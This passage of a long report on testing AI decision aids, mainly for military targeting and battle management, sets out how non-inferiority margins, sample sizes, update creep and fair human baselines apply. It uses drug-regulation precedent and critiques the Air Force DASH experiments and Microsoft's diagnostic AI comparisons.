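But the trial tested one way of working, with one AI product, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. It had no arm in which a single radiologist read the images without AI, so we cannot tell how much of the result came from the AI and how much from second readings adding little for low-risk women. The increase in detections was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, perhaps because the radiologists got used to working with the AI, as Hernström and colleagues suggest.

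### One test for accuracy and another for speed

A military service can write both parts of this reasoning into its pass criterion. For an aid meant to speed up a gunner's decisions, it could require non-inferiority on missed targets, with a margin of three points, and superiority on decision time. The aid must pass both tests. Three invented aids show how the rule works:

| Aid | Change in share of targets missed, in points (95% interval) | Seconds saved per decision (95% interval) | Result |
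|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 (−2 to +2) | 4 (2 to 6) | Pass |
| B | +3 (+1 to +5) | 9 (7 to 11) | Fail, because crews may miss too many targets |
| C | −1 (−3 to +1) | 1 (−1 to 3) | Fail, because the trial did not show a saving |

Aid B saves the most time, but crews can always decide faster by looking less carefully. The accuracy test stops an aid from passing that way. Aid C is a milder version of the blank screen. It does no serious harm, but the service has no good evidence that it helps.

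The pass criterion can also combine two kinds of error. In Kogler's live-fire experiment, soldiers with the aid shot fewer friendly targets but may also have missed more threats. A suitable criterion for an aid against friendly fire would require superiority on friendly targets shot and non-inferiority on threats missed.

Having to pass both tests, like Khosravi and Huo's requirement to beat two baselines, does not raise the chance of a false pass, but it requires a larger trial. The chance of a false pass rises when success on any one endpoint is enough. FDA calculates that a useless drug tested on ten independent endpoints has about a 22% chance of appearing to work on at least one. A trial of a vehicle aid could easily record ten outcomes, including detection time, identification time, false alarms, workload and range.

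Planners therefore have to name both endpoints, and the test for each, before the trial. Otherwise, after seeing the results, the maker of aid B could argue that speed was always the main purpose and that a 6-point margin on missed targets would have been reasonable. The maker of aid C could search the other outcomes for one that happened to improve. EMA's draft similarly advises that if a drug company expects a treatment to be more convenient or less toxic, it should write that advantage into the plan and test it, because a result that confirms a prediction is stronger evidence than one noticed afterwards.

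### Which test comes first

When a trial has a single main endpoint, evaluators can use the same interval to test for non-inferiority and then, if the aid passes, for superiority. They first check whether the interval lies above −*M*, then whether it also lies above zero. The FDA allows this sequence without any statistical correction.

The second test does not add to the risk of a false pass. If the aid is truly worse than the margin allows, any pass is false, but the aid has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the first test and can't reach the second without passing the first. If the aid is truly within the margin but no better than the baseline, passing the first test is correct, and only the second test can give a false pass, again with at most a 2.5% chance. Failing the second test does not cancel the first result, so in MASAI the sequence would have ended with a pass for non-inferiority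 and no claim of superiority.

Regulators have become somewhat stricter about switching from non-inferiority to superiority. In 2000, EMEA accepted the switch if the trial met the strict requirements of a non-inferiority trial. EMA's 2025 draft says that companies should switch only if the trial plan provided for it and controls the overall error rate. This control matters most when other endpoints remain to be tested.

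Claiming non-inferiority after a trial fails to show superiority causes trouble if the trial was planned only to show superiority. Such a trial often has no margin in its plan, so someone has to choose one after seeing the results. EMEA points out that it is always possible to find a margin that produces a pass. If the interval runs from −4 to +3, a margin of five points produces a pass, and an engineer can probably find a plausible argument for it. FDA does not accept such an unplanned finding as sufficient.

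A baseline chosen for a superiority test may also be wrong for a non-inferiority test. Suppose a manufacturer plans to show that crews with its aid beat unaided operators, although units already have older recognition software. Superiority would at least show that the aid contributes something, but finding that aided crews are not much worse than unaided operators is no reason to issue it. If the trial was careless, the same flaws that made superiority harder to show will also make non-inferiority easier to show.

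The order of the tests doesn't change the confidence interval, so none of these problems comes from the arithmetic. A failed superiority test can still support a claim of non-inferiority if the plan already contains a justified margin and the baseline and conduct of the trial suit a non-inferiority test. EMEA recommends setting a margin in advance in any superiority trial where "no worse" might be an acceptable result. For a military aid, the simplest plan is to set the margin and state in advance that the trial will test non-inferiority first and then superiority.

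### How many decisions each test needs

The number of decisions depends mainly on how far the aid's true performance lies from the line it has to clear. When the endpoint is the share of correct decisions, a standard approximation is

decisions per arm = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*d* − *L*)²

where *p*₁ is the aided crews' true accuracy, *p*₂ is the baseline's, and *d* is *p*₁ − *p*₂. *L* is the line, which is 0 for superiority and −*M* for non-inferiority. The figure 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the chance of a false pass to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of passing an aid whose true performance is as assumed.

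For an aid that raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, a superiority test needs 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) ÷ 0.05², or about 900 decisions per arm. The table gives this result with some others:

| Test | Aided crews' true accuracy | Baseline's true accuracy | Distance from the line | Decisions per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiority | 85% | 80% | 5 points | About 900 |
| Non-inferiority, 5-point margin | 80% | 80% | 5 points | About 1,000 |
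| Non-inferiority, 3-point margin | 80% | 80% | 3 points | About 2,800 |
| Non-inferiority, 3-point margin | 79% | 80% | 2 points | About 6,400 |
| Non-inferiority, 3-point margin | 85% | 84% | 4 points | About 1,300 |
| Superiority | 85% | 84% | 1 point | About 20,600 |

A non-inferiority test therefore does not always need fewer decisions than a superiority test. If an aid performs as well as the baseline, showing that it is less than 3 points worse takes about three times as many decisions as showing a real 5-point gain. If the aid is truly 1 point worse, which the margin permits, that number more than doubles.

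The last two rows compare the vehicle aid with the legacy system. A service could establish non-inferiority with about 1,300 decisions per arm, but would need almost 16 times as many to establish that the one-point gain is real. The difference is even larger in MASAI, where, by the same formula, a superiority test would need nearly 600,000 women per arm if the true interval cancer rates matched the observed ones.

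Small trials can support only wide margins. In the blurred round of the Australian weapon experiment, each percentage was based on at most about 108 decisions. If each arm had that many decisions and 80% accuracy, a trial would need a margin of about 15 percentage points to have an 80% chance of passing the aid.

The formula also assumes that every decision is independent, which is untrue when the same crews make many of them. If each crew works in only one arm, evaluators can allow for this by multiplying the number of decisions by

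1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the number of decisions per crew and *r* measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 for independent decisions to 1 for identical ones. With 50 decisions per crew and a modest *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 3.45. The 900 decisions become about 3,100, from more than 60 crews in each arm, and the 2,800 become about 9,700, from more than 190. Planners can reduce these numbers by having every crew work both with and without the aid on different scenes, because differences in skill between crews then largely cancel out.

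## How much loss a non-inferiority margin should allow

If crews identify 84% of vehicles correctly with both the legacy system and a new aid, a non-inferiority test needs about 5,300 decisions per arm with a 2-point margin and about 600 with a 6-point margin. Whoever pays for the trial therefore has a reason to want a wide margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a study of medical trials, mentions earlier reports of wide margins and suggests that researchers may choose them to save time and money. Drug regulators have a method that limits the choice of margin, and a military service can use most of it.

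### How drug regulators set a margin

The FDA first uses past trials to estimate how much benefit the comparator, usually a drug already in use, adds over no treatment. It then uses doctors' judgement to decide how much of that benefit a new drug may lose. This allowed loss is the margin, and it can't exceed the comparator's full benefit. In one of the FDA's examples, the existing drug cures 40% of patients and a placebo cures 30%. A new drug with a cure rate ten points lower than the existing drug's might have no effect, so ten points is the widest possible margin. If the new drug must keep at least half the benefit, the margin is five points.

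Past trials only estimate the comparator's benefit, so FDA normally uses the low end of that estimate's confidence interval. The international guideline ICH E10, which FDA has issued as guidance, has a similar rule that the margin cannot be greater than the smallest effect the comparator would reliably have in the planned trial.

The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that the comparator, streptokinase, cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, with a low estimate of 2.1. The FDA wanted reteplase to keep at least half of the 2.1-point reduction, so the trial had to rule out an increase in deaths of 1.05 points over streptokinase. The trial did so, and the FDA approved the drug.

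Ximelagatran, a drug to prevent strokes, did worse in its trial against warfarin, the standard drug. Six earlier trials of warfarin against a placebo implied that a new drug with 1.9 times warfarin's rate of strokes and similar events might be no better than a placebo, and FDA's method gave a margin of 1.38 times. The observed ratio was 1.39, with an interval from 0.91 to 2.12. Because the interval extends above 1.9, the trial did not rule out that ximelagatran was no better than a placebo. A careless report could still have said that the drugs did not differ significantly, because the interval includes 1.

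Sometimes the method produces no margin. Five of six trials of aspirin after a heart attack found fewer deaths with aspirin, but the largest found slightly more. The FDA concluded that aspirin could not be the comparator in a non-inferiority trial that measures deaths.

These rules may change in Europe, where EMA took comments until 31 May 2026 on a draft that would replace its 2005 guideline on margins. FDA lists its 2016 guidance as final.

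### A margin for a military aid

Suppose earlier tests found that crews identified 84% of vehicles with the legacy sight and 78% with the naked eye. The sight appears to add six points, with an interval from four to eight. A 6-point margin, equal to the whole estimated benefit, may be too wide. If the sight really adds only four points, a new aid that adds nothing to the naked eye is only four points worse than the sight and would pass a large enough trial.

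Under the regulators' method, the widest possible margin would be four points. If the service wanted a new aid to keep at least half the benefit, the margin would be two points.

Keeping half the benefit is not always enough. EMA points out that a comparator's large effect does not by itself make a large loss acceptable. If a thermal sight adds 40 points at night, keeping half the benefit still allows a loss of 20 points, which few commanders would accept. The service also has to judge the loss by its consequences.

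This method also shows that the 3-point margin used for the vehicle aid may be too wide. In that example, the legacy system beats the unaided operator by four points. If the interval for that difference runs from one to seven, the evidence supports a margin of at most one point. The aid's interval against the legacy system runs from −2 to +4, so the aid would fail with that margin.

However, this indirect reasoning is unnecessary if the trial includes unaided operators, whom the vehicle aid beat by two to eight points. The margin against the legacy system then only has to reflect how much performance the service is willing to lose. The EMA considers this three-arm design the best scientifically.

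### The comparator must still work as it did before

When evaluators base a margin on earlier tests, they assume that the comparator still adds as much as it did then, which regulators call the constancy assumption. A sight that added six points in open desert may add only one in a forest or against an enemy with better camouflage, and a two-point margin would then be larger than the sight's whole benefit.

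An easier test range can cause the same problem. In the figures above, crews misidentify 22% of vehicles with the naked eye and 16% with the sight. If an easier range cut both error rates by three quarters, to 5.5% and 4%, a 2-point margin would accept any aid with an error rate below 6%, including one with which crews made more errors than with the naked eye.

The service could avoid this by expressing the margin as a ratio, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did. An increase from 16% to 18% multiplies the error rate by 1.125. On the easy range, the same ratio would allow an increase from 4% to only 4.5%, which is still better than the naked eye. But testing such a small difference would take about 24,000 decisions per arm.

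The FDA prefers margins expressed as ratios for heart drugs because their relative benefit has usually varied less between trials than their absolute benefit. The same may not be true of sights or recognition software. A service could check by comparing past results from easy and difficult ranges.

### The trial must be able to detect a difference

A non-inferiority result also depends on assay sensitivity, which is the trial's ability to distinguish a good treatment from a worse one. Suppose an aid lowers crews' accuracy from 84% to 80%, and the margin is three points. A careful trial should fail the aid, but faults can hide part of the loss, as flat batteries did in the earlier example:

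| Fault in the trial | Average measured loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4 points |
| Scorers record one answer in five wrongly, at random | 2.4 points |
| Half the scenes are so easy that every crew gets them right | 2 points |
| Crews ignore the aid for a third of the vehicles | 2.7 points |

With any of these faults, a large enough trial would pass the aid, even though the scoring errors favour neither arm.

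Even a few departures from the plan can have a large effect. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other arm's treatment and researchers still count them in their original arm, the chance of a false pass can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Crews who ignore an aid in effect switch to the unaided arm, although no crews switch the other way. If they would ignore the aid just as often in combat, the smaller loss measured in the trial is the real effect of issuing it. That result misleads the service only if crews would rely on the aid more once they had it permanently.

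Errors in a trial can help a bad aid pass, but FDA's text of ICH E10 explains that some also make results more variable, which widens the confidence interval and makes non-inferiority harder to show. A careless trial may therefore fail a good aid if the trial is small, or pass a bad one if it is large.

The unaided arm also helps check whether the trial can detect a difference. If the legacy sight beats the naked eye by about its usual six points, the trial can detect a difference of that size. If crews score the same with and without the legacy sight, the service should not accept a non-inferiority result. ICH E10 allows the untreated arm to be smaller than the others, so a service could run this check with fewer unaided crews.

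### Small losses across many updates

Manufacturers can update software much more often than a sight or a vehicle. Suppose crews with the first version of an aid identify 85% of vehicles, and each of five updates lowers their accuracy by two points:

| Version | Crews' accuracy | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | | |
| Update 1 | 83% | −2 | −2 |
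| Update 2 | 81% | −2 | −4 |
| Update 3 | 79% | −2 | −6 |
| Update 4 | 77% | −2 | −8 |
| Update 5 | 75% | −2 | −10 |

Each update is within a 3-point margin of the previous version, but crews end up ten points worse. If the service compared each update with the original version, the second update would already fall outside the margin.

Medical researchers use the term "bio-creep" for a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparator for the next trial (Beryl and Vach, 2011, *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*). *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of heart trials, raises the same concern about companies testing each generation of coronary stents (small tubes that hold arteries open) only against the last.

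With a 3-point margin, an update that was truly two points worse would need about 21,000 crew decisions per arm to have an 80% chance of passing. With 2,200 decisions per arm, it would pass about one time in seven. But a manufacturer that submitted such an update every month would still have five pass in about three years. If the service tested only the algorithm on stored images, it could easily run 21,000 decisions per arm, and most such updates would pass.

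In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated several approval rules. They measured sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. An update had to be non-inferior on both, with a 5-point margin, and superior on at least one, which is stricter than requiring non-inferiority alone.

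In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Both declined steadily when each update was compared only with the version in use. This did not happen under rules that compared each update with every version approved so far and limited the number of false approvals over time.

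Comparing updates only with the original worked badly in a second simulation, where the software improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Suppose updates raise crews' accuracy from 85% to 91%. With a 3-point margin, the next update would pass against the original with any accuracy above 82%, so one bad update could lower accuracy by almost nine points. If the update were compared with every approved version, it would need accuracy above 88% to pass.

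Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance in that second simulation, so the strictest rule may reject or delay useful updates. Both simulations covered software working without people and assumed that the patients stayed the same over time.

### When the baseline has to move

Officers could object that a service can't measure every update against the original forever. Enemies adopt new camouflage, armies buy new sensors, and old test scenes stop resembling the battlefield. Suppose new decoys reduce the accuracy of crews using the original version from 85% to 70%, while crews using an update score 74%. A rule that required at least 82% would reject the update, even though crews score four percentage points higher with it.

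The objection holds for old scores, but the service can still compare the update with the old version. It can keep a copy of the original software and have crews use both versions on current scenes, so that the changed conditions apply to both. It would then find that the update gains four points.

This becomes impossible if the old software can't run on a new sensor. The service could then test both systems before retiring the old one and record any loss. If it allows a total loss of three points from the original and the new system loses two, later updates can lose only one more. However, the estimate of the total loss gets less certain with each change. If two successive comparisons are each accurate to within three points, the combined result is accurate only to within about four.

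The performance of unaided operators can provide another fixed reference point. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing later margins partly on the original comparator's placebo trials. A military service could similarly include unaided crews in every major trial, although their scores would also fall if crews lost their skill at the task.

Even with these methods, Feng and colleagues found it hard to define a bad approval when the ranking of versions keeps changing, because an update that looks worse this month may be better next month. A service may then have to choose a new baseline. A senior official should make that decision openly, with a record of the performance given up, so that passing one update doesn't automatically lower the standard for the next.

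### Who should set the margin

The manufacturer is a poor choice to set the margin because it gains from a wide one, and the programme manager, who has to deliver the system, has a similar interest. Testers can estimate what the legacy system adds and what each margin would cost to test, but they have no special authority to decide how many extra mistakes a unit should accept. The milestone decision authority is better placed to decide because that official will later weigh those mistakes against the aid's benefits. The official should approve the margin and the reasons for it before the trial.

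A loss of three percentage points is easier to judge as a number of events. If a battalion expects to identify 2,000 vehicles in an operation, a 3-point margin allows up to 60 more wrong identifications. If one in ten of those errors leads someone to fire at the wrong vehicle, that is up to six more such attacks. Commanders can say whether this would be tolerable in the mission. The EMA recommends consulting experts and patient representatives about acceptable losses. For a military AI aid, the people consulted could include experienced crews and specialists in civilian harm who do not work for the programme.

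Regulators disagree about whether other benefits justify a wider margin. FDA allows one if a drug has fewer serious side effects or another important advantage. EMA's draft does not let a company widen the margin for advantages it only expects to find. The review of heart trials supports caution, because expected benefits may turn out not to exist. For example, designers expected dissolving stents to need a shorter course of anti-clotting drugs and to cause fewer late clots.

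EMA's position suits a military trial better when the expected benefit is time, because evaluators can measure time in the same trial. They could also build speed into the endpoint. If an answer is useless after ten seconds, they can count only correct identifications made within that limit. Correct answers that a faster aid brings within the limit then count toward the score, and the service doesn't need to guess how many points of accuracy a second is worth.

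The cost of a larger trial is a bad reason for a wide margin. EMA says that if a trial of feasible size can't rule out an important loss, the company should admit this instead of choosing a margin it can meet. A service in this position could still field an aid to meet an urgent need, but it should not claim that the aid passed a meaningful non-inferiority test.

### Separate margins for different errors

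A margin on overall accuracy treats every error as equal. Suppose crews see 1,000 vehicles, of which 900 are hostile and 100 are civilian:

| Result | Legacy system | New aid |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile vehicles missed | 140 of 900 | 120 of 900 |
| Civilian vehicles called hostile | 10 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Total errors | 150 | 145 |
| Overall accuracy | 85% | 85.5% |

The aid slightly improves overall accuracy, so in a large enough trial it would pass even a superiority test. But with the aid, crews call two and a half times as many civilian vehicles hostile.

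The overall result also depends on the mix of vehicles. If half were civilian and crews still made each kind of error at the same rate, overall accuracy would be about 87% with the legacy system and 81% with the aid. A service could approve the aid after testing it among mostly hostile vehicles, then send it to a town with more civilian vehicles, where it did much worse.

The service should therefore set a margin for each serious kind of error and require the aid to pass every test. It might let the share of hostile vehicles missed rise by three percentage points, but let the share of civilian vehicles called hostile rise by only two. The aid in the table would fail the second test because that share rises by 15 points. EMA similarly treats non-inferior safety as a separate objective, with a margin that reflects the acceptable increase in risk.

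Separate margins make trials larger. If crews call 10% of civilian vehicles hostile in both arms, testing a 2-point margin takes about 3,500 civilian vehicles per arm. If one vehicle in ten is civilian, crews in each arm would have to look at about 35,000 vehicles. Evaluators can reduce this number by showing a higher proportion of civilian vehicles, but crews who notice may become more reluctant to call anything hostile. A smaller set of scenes with a realistic mix would help check for this.

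### Equivalence testing in defence

No defence organisation appears to have published a non-inferiority margin for a military AI aid. But defence analysts do have to judge whether two sets of results are close enough, particularly when they want to replace expensive live tests with a simulation.

Metts and Miller (2023), in *Development of Wald-Type and Score-Type Statistical Tests to Compare Live Test Data*, describe a method for comparing simulated torpedo runs with runs in the water. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which supports DOT&E. Their test starts by assuming that the simulated and live results agree. If the data don't reject this assumption, the Pentagon may accredit the simulation for operational testing, though Metts and Miller would limit this to conditions covered by both the simulated and live data.

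Unlike a non-inferiority test, Metts and Miller's method has no margin and requires no evidence that the results are close, so a small sample can make a poor simulation look acceptable. They tested the method on artificial data, using different statistical models to generate the live and simulated results. For hit-or-miss results, their main test detected the difference only about 10% of the time with 60 live runs and 90 simulated ones, but 98% of the time with 400 and 600. They had chosen a small difference and expected to need many runs to detect it reliably. A variant of the test detected it about 43% of the time with the smaller samples, but can raise too many false alarms when one set of results is more variable than the other.

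Analysts could instead use an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval to lie between a lower and an upper margin. For example, they might require the simulated hit rate to be within five percentage points of the live one. But if about 70% of 60 live torpedoes hit, the 95% confidence interval for the live hit rate alone extends nearly 12 points either side. With only 60 live runs, analysts could not show that the simulation was within five points, however many simulated runs they added.

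## Whether the comparison crew gets a fair test

A margin limits how far an aided crew may fall below its baseline, but the limit is of little use if the trial made the baseline crews perform badly. In the vehicle example, unaided operators normally identify 80% of vehicles. Suppose badly adjusted sights cut their score to 70% in the trial. If aided crews scored 78%, the aid would appear to add eight points and could pass a superiority test, even though crews normally score 80% without it. Evaluators can also make the baseline too strong, for instance by using only gunnery school instructors as the unaided operators.

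### Two experiments that found machines "on par"

The US Air Force has published several comparisons of people and AI from its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In these two-week events, software teams build AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and match weapons to targets. The events are meant to develop software, so no tool passed or failed, but a buyer could easily mistake the published figures for trial results.

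*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first event, held in April 2025. Battle managers worked through one combat scenario with their existing tools and training, then a similar one with the new AI tools. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team, said that the human-machine team's average decision time fell seven-fold. That figure describes aided crews, but only their speed. On errors, Cannon compared the machines' answers, rather than the aided crews', with the humans' and called them "on par".

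Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that the same staff did both runs in that order, so they had already practised on a similar scenario by the second run. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it could explain part of the gain. It would be a bigger problem when measuring accuracy, because an aid may add only a few points.

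In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, the tools recommended weapons for identified targets. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that they produced recommendations in under ten seconds, and that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Henley describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance" but doesn't give either side's score or a margin.

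Without a margin, "on par" could mean half a point or fifteen points worse. If evaluators had scored both sides on 20 problems and each side had got 70% right, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −28 to +28 points. Scoring thousands of solutions would not narrow the interval much, because an algorithm that ignores cloud cover will repeat the mistake in every plan where cloud matters.

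Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, was more cautious than the press release. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes him saying that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that pairs a target with an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. A crew may need time and expertise to catch an error like that.

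Claude said that the AI generated ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to generate three. That comparison leaves out checking. If a planner needed two minutes to check each of the ten plans, checking alone would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff needed to write their own. A crew could stop at the first plan that worked, so the real time might be much shorter, but only a timed trial of aided crews can measure it.

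Henley also reports that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. That is useful to the developers, but evaluators should not credit a tool with a correction made after its mistakes are known. Human planners could also raise their scores if someone pointed out their errors and let them answer again.

### The 97% tool and the 48% planners

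DASH-3, in September 2025, produced a much larger difference. Teams had to write courses of action, which are plans that set out a sequence of steps toward a commander's goal. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with only 48% of the human planners' plans. The human planners typically took around 19 minutes, while the tools could produce plans in under a minute.

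Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, described several weaknesses in its human baseline to Breaking Defense (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*). The planners had an hour to solve problems that crossed air, space, sea and electronic warfare, although most had trained for air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organisers also deliberately put the participants under time pressure.

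The planners also didn't have their normal equipment. Real command networks and weapons data are classified, so the experiment used unclassified substitutes that outside companies could work with. A crew using unfamiliar software and substitute data is a poor measure of the legacy system, even if it represents the same unit. The data were new to the AI tools too, but only the planners had old habits to unlearn.

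Both sides received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and data, but the planners forgot or misremembered some of it under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The tool's score therefore partly reflects preparation by human developers, and a unit would need someone to repeat that work whenever the guidance or data changed. Evaluators could have given the planners equivalent help, such as a short table of weapon ranges and success rates.

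These caveats don't explain away a 49-point difference, and forgetting a briefing is a real human weakness that software could help with. But the published figures don't show how much of the difference would remain if experienced crews had used their own systems.

Whether the crew's final plan would work is a better endpoint for fielding decisions than the share of its plans that are viable, because a crew carries out only one plan. Suppose planners write three plans for each problem and only one is viable, but they always recognise which one. They would score 33% on the share of viable plans and still choose a viable plan every time. A crew that picked at random from a tool's ten plans, nine of them viable, would score 90% but choose a bad plan one time in ten.

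### The missing score for the aided crew

The DASH-3 figures compare the algorithm alone with unaided operators. They include no comparable score for planners who used the tools, although the Air Force says that humans will make the final decisions. A crew's score with the tool could be above or below 97%. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the AI's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and gave her team a starting point. A trial should measure the quality of the plans after the crew has worked on them.

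The Air Force may have such data from some events. Henley writes that the final DASH-2 demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance on speed, quantity and quality. The published accuracy comparison, however, concerns the software.

Later public reports have not filled the gap. In May 2026, the Air Force combined tools for three planning steps in a larger experiment called MASH, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and completed five or six with the tool. The team also had another week of practice, and developers had been changing the tools in response to operators' comments. The experiment's laboratory lead reported a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans in the second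 week, but Henley gives no accuracy scores. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed faster decisions.

At another DASH event in July 2026, evaluators compared baseline runs with runs that used companies' tools, which is the right comparison for an aided crew. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that software showed the companies and operators measurements from each run during the event. Rapid feedback helps developers improve a tool, but it would complicate a pass-or-fail trial because the aid and the crew's behaviour could both change between runs. Henley gives no scores for either kind of run.

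### Why the best of several tools looks better than it is

The 97% in DASH-3 is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% is for human planners in general. Even if every tool were equally good, the highest score would tend to come from the luckiest one.

Suppose six tools each have a true success rate of 80%, and evaluators score 50 plans from each. The typical chance error in one tool's score is

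√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) = 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points

If six tools each have a true rate of 80% and their scores are independent, the highest score will be on average about 1.27 standard errors above that rate. That adds about seven points here, so the top-scoring tool would score about 87% on average. If human planners also had a true rate of 80%, that tool would appear to beat them by about seven points without being any better.

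This calculation assumes that all the tools have the same true rate and that every plan succeeds or fails independently. If the 50 plans came from only ten problems, and all five of a tool's plans for a problem worked or failed together, the evaluators would have only ten independent results for each tool, and the expected best score would be about 94%. The bias is smaller if every tool fails on the same hard problems, because the tools' scores then rise and fall together and the winner gains less from luck. With 200 independent plans per tool, the expected best score falls below 84%.

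Luck cannot explain most of the DASH-3 result. If every tool had a true rate of 48% and evaluators scored 50 independent plans from each, the best of six would score about 57% on average, far below the winner's 97%. The winner was almost certainly better than the planners under those conditions. But 97% may overstate its true rate, and is little evidence of how well the other tools did. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports seven teams in DASH-3, six from industry and one from the military, and the published accounts give only the best score.

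A service may still be right to choose the highest scorer, since it wants to buy the best tool. It should then test that tool again on new problems, without changing the software, and use only the new score for the pass criterion. In the example with six equal tools, the winner's expected score in the second test is 80%, because its earlier luck doesn't carry over.

Without a second test, the chance of a false pass also rises, as it does when success on any one of several endpoints is enough. With six tools that are no better than the baseline, it rises from 2.5% to about 14% if their results are independent. A service that can't afford another event could split the problems in half before scoring begins, choose the best-scoring tool on one half and measure it on the other. This gives a fair but less precise estimate.

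### Doctors with and without their books

Microsoft's studies of the AI diagnostic system MAI-DxO show how one change to the human baseline can alter a comparison. The system makes language models work like a panel of doctors who ask questions, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. Microsoft tested it on step-by-step simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) reports that its system reached 80% accuracy with OpenAI's o3 model and 85.5% in its most accurate setting, while general physicians averaged 20%. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the 21 American and British doctors could not use search engines, textbooks or AI, or consult colleagues or specialists. Doctors normally look up rare diseases, so this baseline measured how much they could diagnose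 from memory.

Microsoft published a new version in *Science* in October 2026, this time including doctors with reference materials. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports that the system scored 83% on the difficult cases and these doctors scored 36%. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), adds that doctors without references scored 22%.

| Study | Doctors' conditions | Doctors' accuracy | AI system's accuracy | AI system's lead |
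|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | No reference materials | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| 2026 | No reference materials | 22% | 83% | 61 points |
| 2026 | Textbooks and internet search | 36% | 83% | 47 points |

In the 2026 results, giving doctors access to references cut the system's lead by 14 points, or nearly a quarter. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. It would have been nearly four times as accurate as the doctors without references.

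Comparing the two years is less reliable because Microsoft changed more than the doctors' conditions. The best results in 2026 came from newer OpenAI models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). Microsoft also added more typical emergency cases, on which the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. The system's lead was smaller on those cases, at 33 points, which suggests that the choice of cases can matter as much as access to books.

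The doctors in the stronger baseline still worked alone, although Сизов notes that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. Specialists might have narrowed the lead further, but only testing them could show by how much. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the evaluation was a simulation and did not establish outcomes for patients.

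As in DASH-3, these figures compare the AI alone with people alone. Microsoft presents the system as a way to help medical staff diagnose patients step by step, so a hospital would also want to know how accurate doctors are when they use it.

### Training, time and operators

A fair trial gives each arm the preparation it would have in real use. Aided crews need enough practice to use the tool well, and unaided crews need the same amount of practice on the same kinds of problem. Otherwise the trial measures the effect of the extra training along with that of the aid. If the aided crews get a developer's clear summary of the weapons data, the unaided crews should get a usable one too.

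Equal training hours do not always produce equal skill. A battle manager may have used the current system for ten years and the new one for two days, which puts the aid at a disadvantage. Evaluators can continue training until extra sessions stop improving practice scores, provided the service will give units as much training after fielding.

Both arms should also have the same deadline, and the clock should run until the crew submits its final decision. If a crew receives a plan in eight seconds and spends ten minutes correcting it, the correction time counts too. When speed is the aid's main purpose, evaluators can record how long each crew takes within the shared deadline. The mission and the opposing force should match as closely as possible between arms, as in field tests of whole units.

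The operators should resemble the people who will use the aid, with the same mix of experience. SIGNAL Media reports that the DASH-3 organisers rotated people through the experiment and included both junior and senior staff, so the airman with two years' training was only one member of the group. In a small trial, chance could still put most of the experienced people in one arm. Evaluators can prevent this by pairing operators of similar experience and randomly assigning one of each pair to the aid. They should also record how often the operators already use AI, since crews who have lost some unaided skill that way would make the baseline easier to beat.

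### The order of the runs

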